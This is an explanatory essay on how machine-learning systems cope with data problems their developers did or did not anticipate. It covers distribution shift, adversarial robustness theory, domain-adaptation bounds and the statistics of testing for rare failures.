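# Why AI systems tolerate the data problems their designers anticipated and fail on others

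## Data issues, anticipated and unanticipated

An AI system has a data issue when the data it receives in use are incomplete, inaccurate, degraded, manipulated or unlike the data its developers used to build and test it. Examples include a smear on a camera lens and a blank field in a patient's record. Developers plan for some data issues, which their systems then often tolerate, but nobody thinks of other issues until the system is in use.

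Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article about a 2021 report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), illustrates the difference with two hypothetical targeting errors. In the first, tests show that a camera sometimes mistakes trees for civilians, so the soldiers who use it know to watch for that error. In the second, an infrared sensor picks up the heat of several clustered radiators, and the software classifies them as people. Nothing similar came up in testing, so the soldiers have no reason to doubt the output until after the shooting. The first error resembles a real one. In October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated software for telling military vehicles from civilian ones, and in his video it marked a tree and a person walking in a parking lot as identical targets.

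*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), the report that the article covers, argues that an autonomous system performs as intended only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data used to develop it. Battlefields are harsh, changeable and full of people trying to deceive the system, so the data there will always vary more than the limited sample on which engineers built and verified it. The system can therefore perform worse in the field than in tests, and nobody could have specified some of its failures beforehand.

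This argument supports the claim that such failures exist but doesn't establish how often they occur, which could in principle be once a week or once a decade. In the press release, UNIDIR (2021) quoted Holland Michel as calling autonomous systems "unique" in having failure modes that are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unique" is probably too strong, since any machine that works in an open environment can encounter a condition its designers missed. The problem also isn't limited to neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual risk from unknown influences (the risk that remains after developers have dealt with every known problem) as common to all automated driving systems.

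### Training, testing and distribution shift

Developers do not write the rules of a machine-learning model by hand. They collect examples, each an input such as an image with the correct answer attached, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers come close to the correct ones on average. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, writes the quantity that training minimises as

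$$R^{emp}_m(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

where $h$ is the model, $m$ the number of examples, $x_i$ an input, $y_i$ its correct answer and $L$ a penalty for the gap between the model's answer and the correct one. What the developers care about is the expected penalty over the inputs that the system will meet in use. They cannot compute that, because they do not have those inputs, so the average over the training examples stands in for it.

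Developers hold some examples back to check the result. They use a validation set to choose between versions of the model, and a test set, which plays no part in training, to estimate how well the final version does on new inputs of the same kind. All three sets are samples of the world, as Abrecht and colleagues stress, and a sample can differ from the world in systematic ways. If nobody pointed the infrared sensor at a row of radiators, radiators are missing from both the training and test sets, and their absence doesn't lower the test score.

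A distribution shift is a difference between the statistical make-up of the data a system encounters in use and that of its training or test data. Abrecht and colleagues describe two causes. The sensor can change, for instance as it ages, or the world can change. Electric scooters, for example, appeared on the roads after many teams had collected their data, and a detector without a category for scooter riders would generally class them as pedestrians. An early scooter rider was also an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one unlike those in the training data. A shift can also occur without OOD inputs. If a car's test images came mostly from daytime but it drives mostly at night, its error rate can rise even though every scene is of a familiar type.

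Even without any shift, developers who sample the right environment in the right way may still collect no examples of something rare. Varshney notes that the model's answer for such inputs depends entirely on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into the learning method.

Developers limit the problem by stating the conditions in which the system is meant to work, called the operational design domain (ODD). For driving, the standard definition from the Society of Automotive Engineers includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. A highway driving system on a mountain road is outside its ODD, so its failure there would be no surprise. But an ODD describes conditions in words, while the model receives pixels. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to determine every relevant property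 of the world, and at the level of pixels the possible combinations are practically infinite.

So an issue can fall well inside the ODD and still be unanticipated. One of their examples is a road sign that requires drivers to stop and resembles nothing in the training data. The gap in the data has existed since development but does no harm until a car encounters the sign. The model then misreads it, and the car may drive on. The car may also stop if the model happens to confuse the sign with another that requires stopping, in which case the gap stays hidden.

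### The kinds of data issue

Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, list four categories as the most common:

- Incomplete data: a weapon meant to attack only machines collects too little information about a building and targets the people there.
- Low-quality data: a speck of dust on a sensor, in a particular light, leads an algorithm to class a civilian object as military.
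- Incorrect or false data: researchers put tape on a 35 mph sign so that the 3 looked more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85.
- Discrepancies between development and deployment: a weapon trained on examples of Russian uniforms is less reliable against Chinese ones.

Only the Tesla example describes a real event. The building and the speck of dust are Holland Michel's own illustrations. The building example comes from his interview with Popular Science, and the speck of dust comes from Law in Action's *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes*, which also includes the uniforms example.

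The categories overlap. Dust on the lens is low-quality data, and if every development image came from a clean lens, it is also a discrepancy. The list is also open-ended. In one of the British Academy's *10-Minute Talks*, the speaker says he is sure that his own taxonomy of 15 types of "dark data" (data that people lack, or have and do not use) is incomplete, because new sources of data keep creating new kinds of problem. Even with a complete list, a team could write "low-quality data" in its plans and never test the system with dust on the lens in slanting light. An anticipated data issue, in the strict sense, is one that the developers deliberately represented in the requirements, the training data, the input checks or the tests. An unanticipated issue is one that they did not deliberately represent in any of these, though the training data may contain it by chance.

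### How developers build tolerance

Much of the work deals with corruptions, changes such as noise or blur that degrade an input but leave the correct answer the same. The usual method is augmentation, in which a developer takes a training photograph labelled "pedestrian", blurs a copy and adds it to the training data with the same label. If the model answers "pedestrian" for the sharp picture and "lamp post" for the blurred one, the penalty $L$ goes up, so training moves the model towards answers that don't depend on the blur. But somebody has to choose the type of blur, its strength and how often it occurs. Raindrops on the lens count towards the average penalty only if a developer thinks of them and writes code to imitate them, or collects photographs that have them.

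Designers who anticipate missing values can write rules to handle them. If a patient's record has no blood pressure reading, the software might insert the median of the other patients' readings and flag it so that the model can treat it differently from a measured value. This rule works to the extent that its assumption about why values are missing is right. In *The Unknown Unknowns of Missing Data*, Brinkley lists several causes in health research, including patients dropping out of follow-up, the merging of data sources, changes in record-keeping and human error. A rule that works for random clerical omissions can be badly misleading if the sickest patients are the ones without readings. A dead sensor that keeps sending its last value or a zero does not trigger the rule, because the software still receives a number.

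An input check can raise an alarm if a temperature is impossible or if a camera frame is identical to the last fifty. A runtime monitor watches inputs or outputs during use and triggers a warning, a refusal or a fallback. The trigger can be the model's own confidence. With what statisticians call the reject option, the model declines to answer when its confidence is low, and a person decides instead. Varshney points out that models commonly report low confidence near the boundary between two answers, which makes sense only where training examples are plentiful. Where there are none, the boundary's position is close to arbitrary, so a model can be confident about an input far from the boundary for no good reason. He recommends always sending rare combinations of features to a person.

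Redundant sensors are the remaining standard measure. A car with both radar and a camera can compare the two, and fog that obscures the camera's view may not affect the radar. Abrecht and colleagues list combining sensors in this way (sensor fusion) as a defence against inputs designed to fool a single network, along with adversarial training, in which developers train the model on such inputs. But Spazian and colleagues warn that redundancy can make a system more complex and can weaken human oversight through automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without checking it.

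The four measures need different amounts of foresight. Augmentation and rules for missing values address the problems their designers had in mind and perhaps some similar ones. A second sensor can also catch problems nobody anticipated. An ordinary camera next to the infrared one might well have shown that the "people" were radiators, even if no engineer had thought about radiators. But a second sensor helps only if the two do not go wrong together, and someone has to judge that beforehand.

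### Four cases

Whether the developers foresaw an issue and whether the system copes with it are separate questions, and the answers give four cases.

| Case | What the developers did | What happens in use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipated and handled | Trained and tested for it | The system copes, as expected | Mild blur from a vibrating camera |
| Anticipated and accepted as a risk | Recorded the weakness and warned users, or excluded the condition from the ODD | The system may fail, and users can watch for it | Trees mistaken for people |
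| Unanticipated but covered by varied training data | Nothing by design | The system copes, though nobody had grounds to promise it | Scratched lenses, where the training photographs happen to include many |
| Unanticipated and uncovered | Nothing | The system fails, and users have no warning | Clustered radiators |

Developers sometimes deliberately cover data issues they have not anticipated. Abrecht and colleagues suggest that developers record data in many real-world situations, rather than on the test track, because such recordings pick up details that nobody specified. The developers know they are getting many such details, but not which ones. How much this can cover depends on how much varied data exists. UNIDIR's *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes high-quality, diverse and relevant real-world data sets as scarce for military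 and other security uses.

Before deployment, scratched lenses and clustered radiators look the same to developers, since neither appears in a plan or a test result. Once somebody writes a test for scratches, they become an anticipated issue. This makes unanticipated issues hard to study, because a researcher has to name an issue before measuring how well a system tolerates it.

The same kind of issue can be anticipated at one strength and unanticipated at another. If a team augments its images with blur up to a certain strength, any stronger blur is unanticipated, even though "blur" is on the team's checklist. Combinations of anticipated conditions can also be unanticipated. Popular Science describes a hypothetical camera, trained in the glare of a desert test range, that misreads the reflection of a headlight on a foggy morning. Its developers might have tested fog and headlights separately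 but never together. With ten conditions at three levels each, a team needs 30 tests to try every level of each condition on its own and 59,049 to try every combination. Few teams will test every combination, and roads, let alone battlefields, present more than ten conditions.

### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

The literature has two conflicting vocabularies for these issues. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrases "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" famous. KMWorld's *Beyond the Unknown Unknowns* recounts that he told a press conference on 12 February 2002 that there are things "we know we do not know" and others "we don't know we don't know". Holland Michel uses "known unknowns" for failures that are certain to occur but impossible to anticipate, in that people know something will go wrong but not what.

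In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich uses the same terms in a much milder sense. Known unknowns are the uncertain aspects of the world that a computer can reason about explicitly. For example, a diagnostic program does not know which disease a patient has, but it has a variable for the disease, with a probability for each possible value, and it revises these probabilities as symptoms and laboratory results come in. Unknown unknowns are the aspects of the world that the system's models leave out.

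Dietterich gives two reasons why a model will always leave something out. First, no one can list all of an action's conditions or all of its consequences. An engineer can list what a car engine needs in order to start (fuel, a charged battery, working parts) and still omit the condition that there be no potato in the tail pipe. Second, a complete model would be undesirable even if it were possible. As a rough rule, a learned model's error rises with its complexity and falls with the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an extremely large amount of data.

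The radiators are therefore a known unknown for Holland Michel and an unknown unknown for Dietterich. Both are right, because Holland Michel is describing what people know about the system and Dietterich is describing what the system's own model contains. i2Insights' *How can we know unknown unknowns?* shows why it matters whose ignorance is meant. One person can plausibly say that another is unaware of a gap in their knowledge, but it is hard to make sense of someone claiming to be unaware of a particular gap in their own. Developers cannot list their own unknown unknowns, although an outside tester might find some of them.

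Dietterich's usage suits AI systems better, if it is extended to cover developers as well as the system. An unknown unknown is then a possibility that neither the system's model nor its developers' analysis represents. Heavy snow that the engineers discussed and excluded from the ODD is not an unknown unknown, even if the model does not represent snow. The term is also narrower than "unanticipated data issue". If an engineer mentions radiators at a meeting and the minutes record it, but no requirement, training image, input check or test ever includes one, radiators are no longer an unknown unknown. They are still an unanticipated data issue, and the soldiers face the same risk as before.

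## Learning theory: what robustness to a specified set of problems guarantees

Ordinary training minimises the average penalty $L$ over the training examples as they stand. To make a model tolerate certain changes to its input, developers can instead minimise the average of the worst penalties that those changes produce:

$$\min_{h}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \max_{t\in T}\ L(h(t(x_i)), y_i)$$

As before, $h$ is the model, $m$ the number of examples, $x_i$ an input and $y_i$ its correct answer. $T$ is the perturbation set, which contains the input changes that the training method covers, and $t$ is one of those changes. For example, if $t$ is a particular blur, $t(x_i)$ is the blurred image. The inner maximum finds the change that causes the largest error on each example. The outer minimum finds the model for which these largest errors are smallest on average. $T$ normally includes "no change",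 so the model also has to do well on clean inputs.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses this form of the objective for small changes to an image's pixels. Developers can rarely find the worst change exactly, so adversarial training approximates it with a search algorithm. The algorithm alters the image in small steps, each in the direction that raises the penalty fastest, and pulls the result back whenever it leaves $T$. The model then trains on the altered image. Augmentation is usually weaker because it draws changes from $T$ at random instead of searching for the worst one.

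Suppose $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and training brings the objective down to zero. Then no change in $T$ makes the model wrong on any training example. With enough examples, a statistical argument can extend this to new examples of the same kind. But the objective doesn't include changes outside $T$. For any input $z$ that no change in $T$ can produce from a training example, a second model could give a different answer at $z$ and the same answers everywhere else. Both models would have the same score, but at most one would be right about $z$.

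### Two speed sensors

For example, a vehicle might have two speed sensors and report the average of their readings. Its designers anticipated missing readings, so if one sensor sends nothing, the system uses the other. Here $T$ has three members: no change, loss of the first reading and loss of the second. At a true speed of 5 m/s, each working sensor reads 5, so the system reports 5 in all three cases. Its worst-case error over $T$ is zero, the lowest possible.

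Then the first sensor sticks at 20 m/s. No reading is missing, so the backup rule doesn't apply, and the system reports (20 + 5)/2 = 12.5 m/s.

A more cautious team might add a rule that flags any disagreement above 3 m/s. The readings now differ by 15 m/s, so this rule would catch the fault. But the design scores the same on $T$ with or without the rule, because the sensors agree in all three cases. A team that chose between designs by score alone would have no reason to include it.

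The disagreement rule also guarantees that if at least one sensor is right and the rule raises no flag, the other sensor is off by at most 3 m/s, so the average is off by at most 1.5 m/s. This holds whether the cause is sticking, drift, electrical noise or something nobody has thought of, because it depends only on the size of the error. The guarantee does not apply when both sensors are wrong. If a fault shifts both up by 6 m/s, the system reports 11 m/s when the true speed is 5. If both sensors count wheel turns and the wheels lock on ice, both read zero while the vehicle slides. Even a stricter disagreement threshold would not catch either fault, because the two sensors still agree.

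The rule can also respond late. If the sensor sticks at 20 while the vehicle is travelling at 20, the rule does not detect the fault until the vehicle slows below 17.

### Models that score alike and fail differently

The two speed systems differ because their designers made different decisions, but models can also differ when the same team trains them on the same data with the same code. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Which one it returns then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed (the starting number for the random steps in training).

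One of the simplest cases D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model of epidemics, a disease has a daily transmission rate $\beta$, and people stay infectious for $D$ days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days fits the early data as well as a rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days, because both give growth of 0.2 a day. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infectious at the peak with the first pair of values, and only about 4.5% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

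They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. On the ordinary test images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. They found no reliable relationship between a copy's accuracy on the ordinary images and its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

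The evidence of underspecification is the spread in the 50 copies' scores on pixelated images. A team could easily have ended up with a copy that scored 17% or one that scored 22%, and the ordinary test would not have revealed which. The fall from 75.9% to 19.7% is not itself evidence of underspecification, because it occurred in all 50 copies and a pixelation test on any one of them would have revealed it. The spread was smaller for changes in brightness, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, so ordinary training apparently determines how a model responds to brightness much more firmly than how it responds to pixelation.

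In another experiment, closer to a data problem in real use, the researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in their random starting values for the last stage of training. Their scores varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. The new camera supplied only 287 test images, against 3,712 in the ordinary set, but the extra variation was more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but differed clearly in reliability on the new one.

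D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for any behaviour that ordinary tests don't guarantee. Such a test would have exposed the camera problem to a team that thought to try another camera.

### Putting more changes into the set

An obvious response is to enlarge $T$, which works well in the speed example. If the team adds "one sensor stuck at 20", the design without the disagreement rule gets a bad score. In other cases, making a model more tolerant of one change makes it less tolerant of another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that for some data there are two kinds of change such that no model can do better than guessing against both.

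The proof uses an artificial task. In a numerical example, a model has to decide whether the correct answer is +1 or −1 from one strong reading and 10,000 weak ones. The strong reading equals the correct answer most of the time. Each weak reading leans towards the correct answer by only 0.02 on average, with random noise of standard deviation 1.

One possible model uses only the strong reading. If an attacker shifts every reading by 0.04, the strong reading keeps its sign and the model's answer doesn't change, but changing the strong reading alone by 2 flips the answer. Another model adds up the weak readings. Their sum favors the correct answer by 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so this model is right about 98% of the time. Changing a single reading by 2 hardly affects its accuracy, but shifting every reading by 0.04 moves the sum by 400, which makes the model wrong about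 98% of the time.

Tramèr and Boneh show that every model faces this dilemma. Averaged over the two kinds of attack, any model's error rate is at least 50%, the same as always answering +1. They prove nearly the same result for small shifts to every reading combined with rotations and translations of an image-like grid. Both proofs assume this data distribution and an attacker who picks the worst change for each input. Tramèr and Boneh caution that real data are much more complex, so the theorems may not apply to them.

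In their experiments on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR10), the conflict was milder. A model trained against several kinds of change usually made 5 to 10% more errors than models trained against each kind separately. Some of these extra errors came from the training method. Maini and colleagues improved the search for the worst change by comparing all the kinds of change at every step, while earlier methods searched for each kind separately. Against three kinds of pixel change on CIFAR10, their model classified 47.0% of images correctly, compared with 40.6% for simpler methods.

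Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for certain simple models in their artificial task, an attacker who combines a weakened rotation with weakened noise does more damage than one who chooses either at full strength. They observed the same pattern in networks trained on real images. A team that has trained its model against rotation and against noise therefore can't assume that the model will tolerate weaker versions of the two combined.

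Developers can also specify a set of distributions instead of a set of changes to individual inputs. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, called distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to minimise its error on the worst distribution in the set. The set can include a shift such as more driving at night, but developers still have to choose it, and the guarantee doesn't cover distributions outside it.

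### Bounding the error on different data

Learning theory also has results about data that differ from the training data in ways nobody listed. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a well-known one. Leaving aside the error from finite samples, it is

$$\varepsilon_{use}(h)\ \le\ \varepsilon_{train}(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(D_{train},D_{use})+\lambda$$

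Here $\varepsilon_{train}(h)$ is the model's error rate on data of the kind it was trained on, and $\varepsilon_{use}(h)$ is its error rate in use. The divergence $d$ measures how much the inputs differ between training and use. Any two models in the class the developers are choosing from may disagree more often on one distribution than on the other, and $d$ is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rates. The last term, $\lambda$, is the best joint error, the lowest total of the two error rates that any single model in the class achieves. If $\lambda$ is large, no model in the class suits both kinds of data, and training on one can't be expected to produce a good model for the other.

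The proof takes three steps. The model's error in use is at most the best joint model's error in use plus the rate at which the two models disagree there. That disagreement rate is at most their disagreement rate on the training distribution plus $\tfrac12 d$, by the definition of $d$. The models can disagree on the training distribution only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates. Adding these inequalities gives the bound. If the training error is 2%, half the divergence is 5% and the best joint error is 3%, the error in use is at most 10%.

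The theorem covers questions with two possible answers and assumes that the samples are independent draws from each distribution. It doesn't assume that the developers know how the data will change, so it also applies to changes they didn't anticipate, but measuring $d$ requires inputs from both settings. The developers don't need the correct answers for these inputs. They train a classifier to tell which setting each input came from, and the more easily it can do this, the larger the divergence. Before deployment, however, they have no inputs from conditions that nobody has met. The speed system's developers can record a million readings on test drives without learning how far those differ from the readings of a sensor that will stick next winter.

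Designers could try to allow for every possible distribution. However, $d$ can be as large as 2, so the bound then permits an error rate of 100%, a limit that holds for any model. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) treat not knowing the distribution as a safety problem distinct from ordinary risk, where the probabilities are known and only the outcome is uncertain. Designers also can't adapt a model to a distribution they can't know. Importance reweighting, an adaptation method described by Liu and colleagues, gives a training example more weight if inputs like it are more common in use than in training. If night scenes are 10% of the training data and 60% of the data in use, each night example counts six times. Designers need to know the 60% figure to set this weight, and if the training data contains no night scenes, there are no examples to reweight.

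After deployment, developers can collect inputs and estimate $d$, but two problems remain. One is that finite samples add a term to the bound. For a very simple class of models, with a VC dimension of 10 (it can label some set of 10 inputs in every possible way, but no larger set), and 100,000 inputs from each setting, this term is about 0.2 at 95% confidence, which raises the 10% in the example above to about 30%. Neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so for them the bound is usually too loose to give a useful number.

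The other problem is that the bound limits only the average error. If a sensor sticks in one vehicle out of 10,000, half the divergence rises by at most 0.0001, and the bound correctly implies that the fleet's average error hardly changes, even though the speed in that vehicle is still wrong by 7.5 m/s.

A large divergence doesn't prove that a model will fail, either. Suppose a new camera prints a small logo in the corner of every image. A classifier could then separate old images from new ones perfectly, and $d$ could be close to its maximum. A pedestrian detector that ignores the corner would still work as well as before.

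### From a smaller set of changes to a larger one

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, apply similar reasoning to perturbation sets. Developers train a model against a source set $T$, but in use it encounters perturbations from a larger target set $T'$ that contains $T$. The paper asks how much worse the model does on $T'$ than on $T$.

They split the model into a part $\phi$ that turns the input into a list of numbers, called features, and a part that turns the features into an answer. The variation $V(\phi, T')$ is the largest distance between the features of any two altered versions of the same input, averaged over inputs. Writing $R_T$ for the expected worst-case penalty over $T$, their theorem is

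$$R_{T'}(h)-R_{T}(h)\ \le\ \rho\,\sigma\,V(\phi,T')$$

The constant $\sigma$ limits how fast the model's output can change with the features, and $\rho$ limits how fast the penalty can change with the output. The theorem assumes both limits exist. Under that assumption, if no change in the larger set moves the features much, robustness to the smaller set carries over to the larger one.

Developers who don't know $T'$ can't compute $V(\phi, T')$, so the theorem's second assumption is that an "expansion function" exists. This function bounds the variation over $T'$ given the variation over $T$, for every feature extractor in the class, and the bound must shrink to zero as the variation over $T$ does. Dai and colleagues prove that such a function exists for certain linear features when both sets consist of small additive changes. They also give a case where none exists, in which $T$ contains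 only the unaltered input and the variation over $T$ is therefore always zero, whatever the variation over $T'$ is.

The speed sensors are another such case, with the reported speed as the feature. At a true speed of 5, the reported speed is 5 under every change in $T$, so its variation is zero. Adding the stuck sensor to make $T'$ lets the reported speed range from 5 to 12.5, a variation of 7.5. A function that is zero at zero cannot give a limit of 7.5 when the variation under $T$ is zero. Perfect tolerance of missing readings therefore implies nothing about tolerance of stuck ones, even with the same two sensors.

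Whether neural networks have an expansion function is an open question. Dai and colleagues measured 315 saved versions of networks during training and found that variation over the larger set stayed below a modest multiple of the variation over the smaller one. But they tested only pairs of small pixel changes, which are fairly similar to each other. They also built a training method that penalises variation over $T$. On CIFAR10, a network trained in the usual way against tiny pixel changes was right on 47.47% of images under those changes, but on only 2.48% when the attacker could also use stronger pixel changes, spatial distortions and recolouring. The new method raised accuracy against this wider range of attacks to 12.59%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 82.83% to 72.91%. The theory evidently helped, but the network still misclassified about seven in eight images under the wider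 range of attacks. Dai and colleagues also warn that their bounds can be loose.

### Learning the set from failures

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) makes no assumptions about the perturbation set $T$, so the learning algorithm needs another source of information about it. In one version, this is a "perfect attack oracle", a procedure that takes a model and an example and either finds a change in $T$ that makes the model wrong or confirms that there is none. The simplest algorithm in the paper calls the oracle on each training example, updates the model after every successful attack, and stops when a full pass produces no successful attacks.

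This works for exactly those classes of models that are online learnable. A class is online learnable if some method that learns from one example at a time makes at most a fixed number of mistakes, even when an opponent chooses the examples, as long as some model in the class fits them all. The smallest such number is the Littlestone dimension of the class. For example, suppose the only unknown in a fault detector is its threshold, which can take 1,024 values. A method that always tries the middle of the remaining range halves the possibilities with each mistake, so it makes at most 10 mistakes. If the threshold can be any real number, an opponent can keep choosing cases between the ones already tried, so there is no limit on the number of mistakes.

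The oracle still depends on foresight. As Montasser and colleagues acknowledge, whoever programs a perfect oracle has to specify $T$ inside it, and $T$ won't include an issue the programmer never considered. They also analyse imperfect attack programs, but then the guarantee covers only future attacks by the same program, provided that the program doesn't adapt.

The remaining version needs no oracle. Attackers try changes on the deployed model, and after each success the learning algorithm receives the altered input with its correct answer and updates the model. If some model in the class withstands every change in $T$, the number of successful attacks never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, which is 10 in the threshold example. The paper also proves that some failures are unavoidable in general. In the threshold example, even an algorithm that knows the distribution of unaltered data perfectly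 can suffer about five successful attacks before it has learned enough.

So a system can learn to tolerate problems that nobody anticipated, but only through actual failures. That may be acceptable for a spam filter, where a mistake wastes a few seconds and users report it, but it is a poor way for a vehicle to learn if each of the ten failures can be a crash. Somebody also has to notice each failure and supply the correct answer. If the speed system reports 12.5 m/s and nobody measures the true speed, the system has nothing to learn from.

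### Why broad robustness isn't impossible

The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, state roughly that all learning methods do equally well on inputs outside the training data when performance is averaged over all possible problems. This does not prove that systems can tolerate only the problems on their designers' list.

For example, if the correct answer to each of three unseen inputs is either yes or no, there are eight possible combinations of correct answers. Whatever a model answers, it gets all three right in one combination, two right in three combinations, one right in another three, and none right in the last. Its average score across the eight combinations is 1.5 out of 3, the same as expected from tossing a coin.

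This is a weak argument against robustness because the average treats all eight combinations as equally likely. Suppose the three inputs are a blurred, a pixelated and a darkened copy of a training photograph of a pedestrian. A corruption by definition leaves the correct answer the same, so only one of the eight combinations can occur, and a model that recognises the scene gets all three right. Recognising the scene may be very hard, but no theorem about averages over all problems rules it out. People often recognise objects through distortions they have never seen, so broad robustness on natural images is at least possible for some learners. D'Amour and colleagues also suggest that training a model towards the right assumptions need not lower its ordinary accuracy.

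The theorems establish that success outside the training data always depends on assumptions about the world, which may be wrong. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend building some of them in deliberately, for example by excluding input features that have no causal connection with the outcome. The speed system could similarly assume a physical limit on acceleration. A jump from 5 to 20 m/s in a tenth of a second would require an acceleration of 150 m/s², far beyond what any ordinary road vehicle can achieve. Checking acceleration would catch any fault that makes the readings jump like this, even when both sensors jump together and the disagreement rule misses it, but it would not catch a slow drift in both.

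## The statistics of testing: what a clean record says about failures not yet seen

Developers who can't prove that a system will tolerate unlisted faults can still run it and count the failures. Suppose they run it $n$ times and it never fails. If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

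$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\ \approx\ \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{n}$$

The first approximation holds because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and the second because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 10,000 clean trials the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. A system with a higher failure rate than that would fail at least once in over 95% of tests of 10,000 trials.

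The rule holds regardless of how the system works or which faults its developers thought of, provided the trials include the conditions of use in their real proportions. Suppose 1% of a car's driving is in fog, and the car completes 10,000 trials without failure, all in clear weather. It could still fail every time in fog, so the bound on its overall failure rate is about 1.03%, not 0.03%. If the developers had instead drawn the trials at random from real driving, about 100 would have been in fog. With no failures, the bound would then be 0.03% overall and 3% in fog, even if nobody on the team had thought of fog.

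Testers can also easily collect cases that are not independent. At 30 frames a second, 10,000 consecutive frames of video last less than six minutes and show one stretch of road in one kind of weather, so they are closer to one trial than to 10,000.

Even a perfect random sample can miss rare conditions. A condition that occurs once in 100,000 trials has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000. A system that fails every time the condition occurs can still be well within the bound, but if it makes a million decisions a day, it averages ten such failures a day. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that a system that makes only a few predictions can do much worse than its true error rate through bad luck alone.

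### Two systems with the same failure rate

Most tests find failures, and developers then repair the causes. How much these repairs help depends on whether the failures come from a few common faults or many rare ones. Suppose two systems each fail about once per 100 hours. System A has 10 kinds of fault, and each occurs once per 1,000 hours. System B has 10,000 kinds, and each occurs once per million hours. Developers test both systems for 10,000 hours and then repair every kind of fault they observed.

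| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures during the test | 100 | 100 |
| Kinds of fault that occur at least once | 10 | About 100 |
| Kinds that occur exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 99 |
| Failure rate after the repairs | Almost zero | Once per 101 hours |

If a fault occurs at random at a constant rate $r$, the chance that it doesn't occur in $T$ hours is $e^{-rT}$. For each kind of fault in system A, that chance is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000, so the developers almost certainly see all ten kinds. For each kind in system B, it is $e^{-0.01}$, or about 99%. The developers repair about 100 of system B's 10,000 kinds, so it keeps 99% of its failure rate. Cutting the rate by 90% would take 2,300 hours of testing for A and 2.3 million hours, about 260 years on one machine, for B.

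Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote about self-driving cars in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). He argued that if surprises on the road have a heavy tail, meaning that a very large number of rare ones together cause a substantial share of the failures, a company that drives, finds problems and fixes them will eventually stop making much progress.

Real systems presumably lie somewhere between A and B, so early progress can be misleading. Imagine a system with five kinds of fault that each occur once per 1,000 hours and 5,000 kinds that each occur once per million hours. It also starts at one failure per 100 hours. The same testing and repairs improve it to one failure per 200 hours, but then it hardly improves for decades.

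### Estimating what has not yet appeared

The failure rate during the test can't distinguish A from B, because it is the same for both. The number of repeats can. The statistician I. J. Good published a suitable estimate in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. If testers have recorded $N$ problems, and $N_1$ kinds of problem have occurred exactly once, then

$$P(\text{next problem is of a new kind})\ \approx\ \frac{N_1}{N}$$

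A problem in the record would have been new to someone who had seen only the others if its kind occurred just once. This is true of $N_1$ of the $N$ problems, so the Good–Turing estimate, $N_1/N$, is about 0/100 for system A and 99/100 for system B.

The same count also gives a failure rate. If kind $i$ occurs at rate $r_i$, the expected number of kinds that occur exactly once in $T$ hours is

$$E[N_1]\ =\ \sum_i r_iT\,e^{-r_iT}\ =\ T\sum_i r_i\,e^{-r_iT}$$

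The last sum is the expected combined rate of all the kinds of failure that have not yet occurred. So $N_1/T$ estimates the failure rate that will remain after developers repair everything they have seen. For system B the estimate is 99/10,000, or 0.0099 failures an hour, which is correct.

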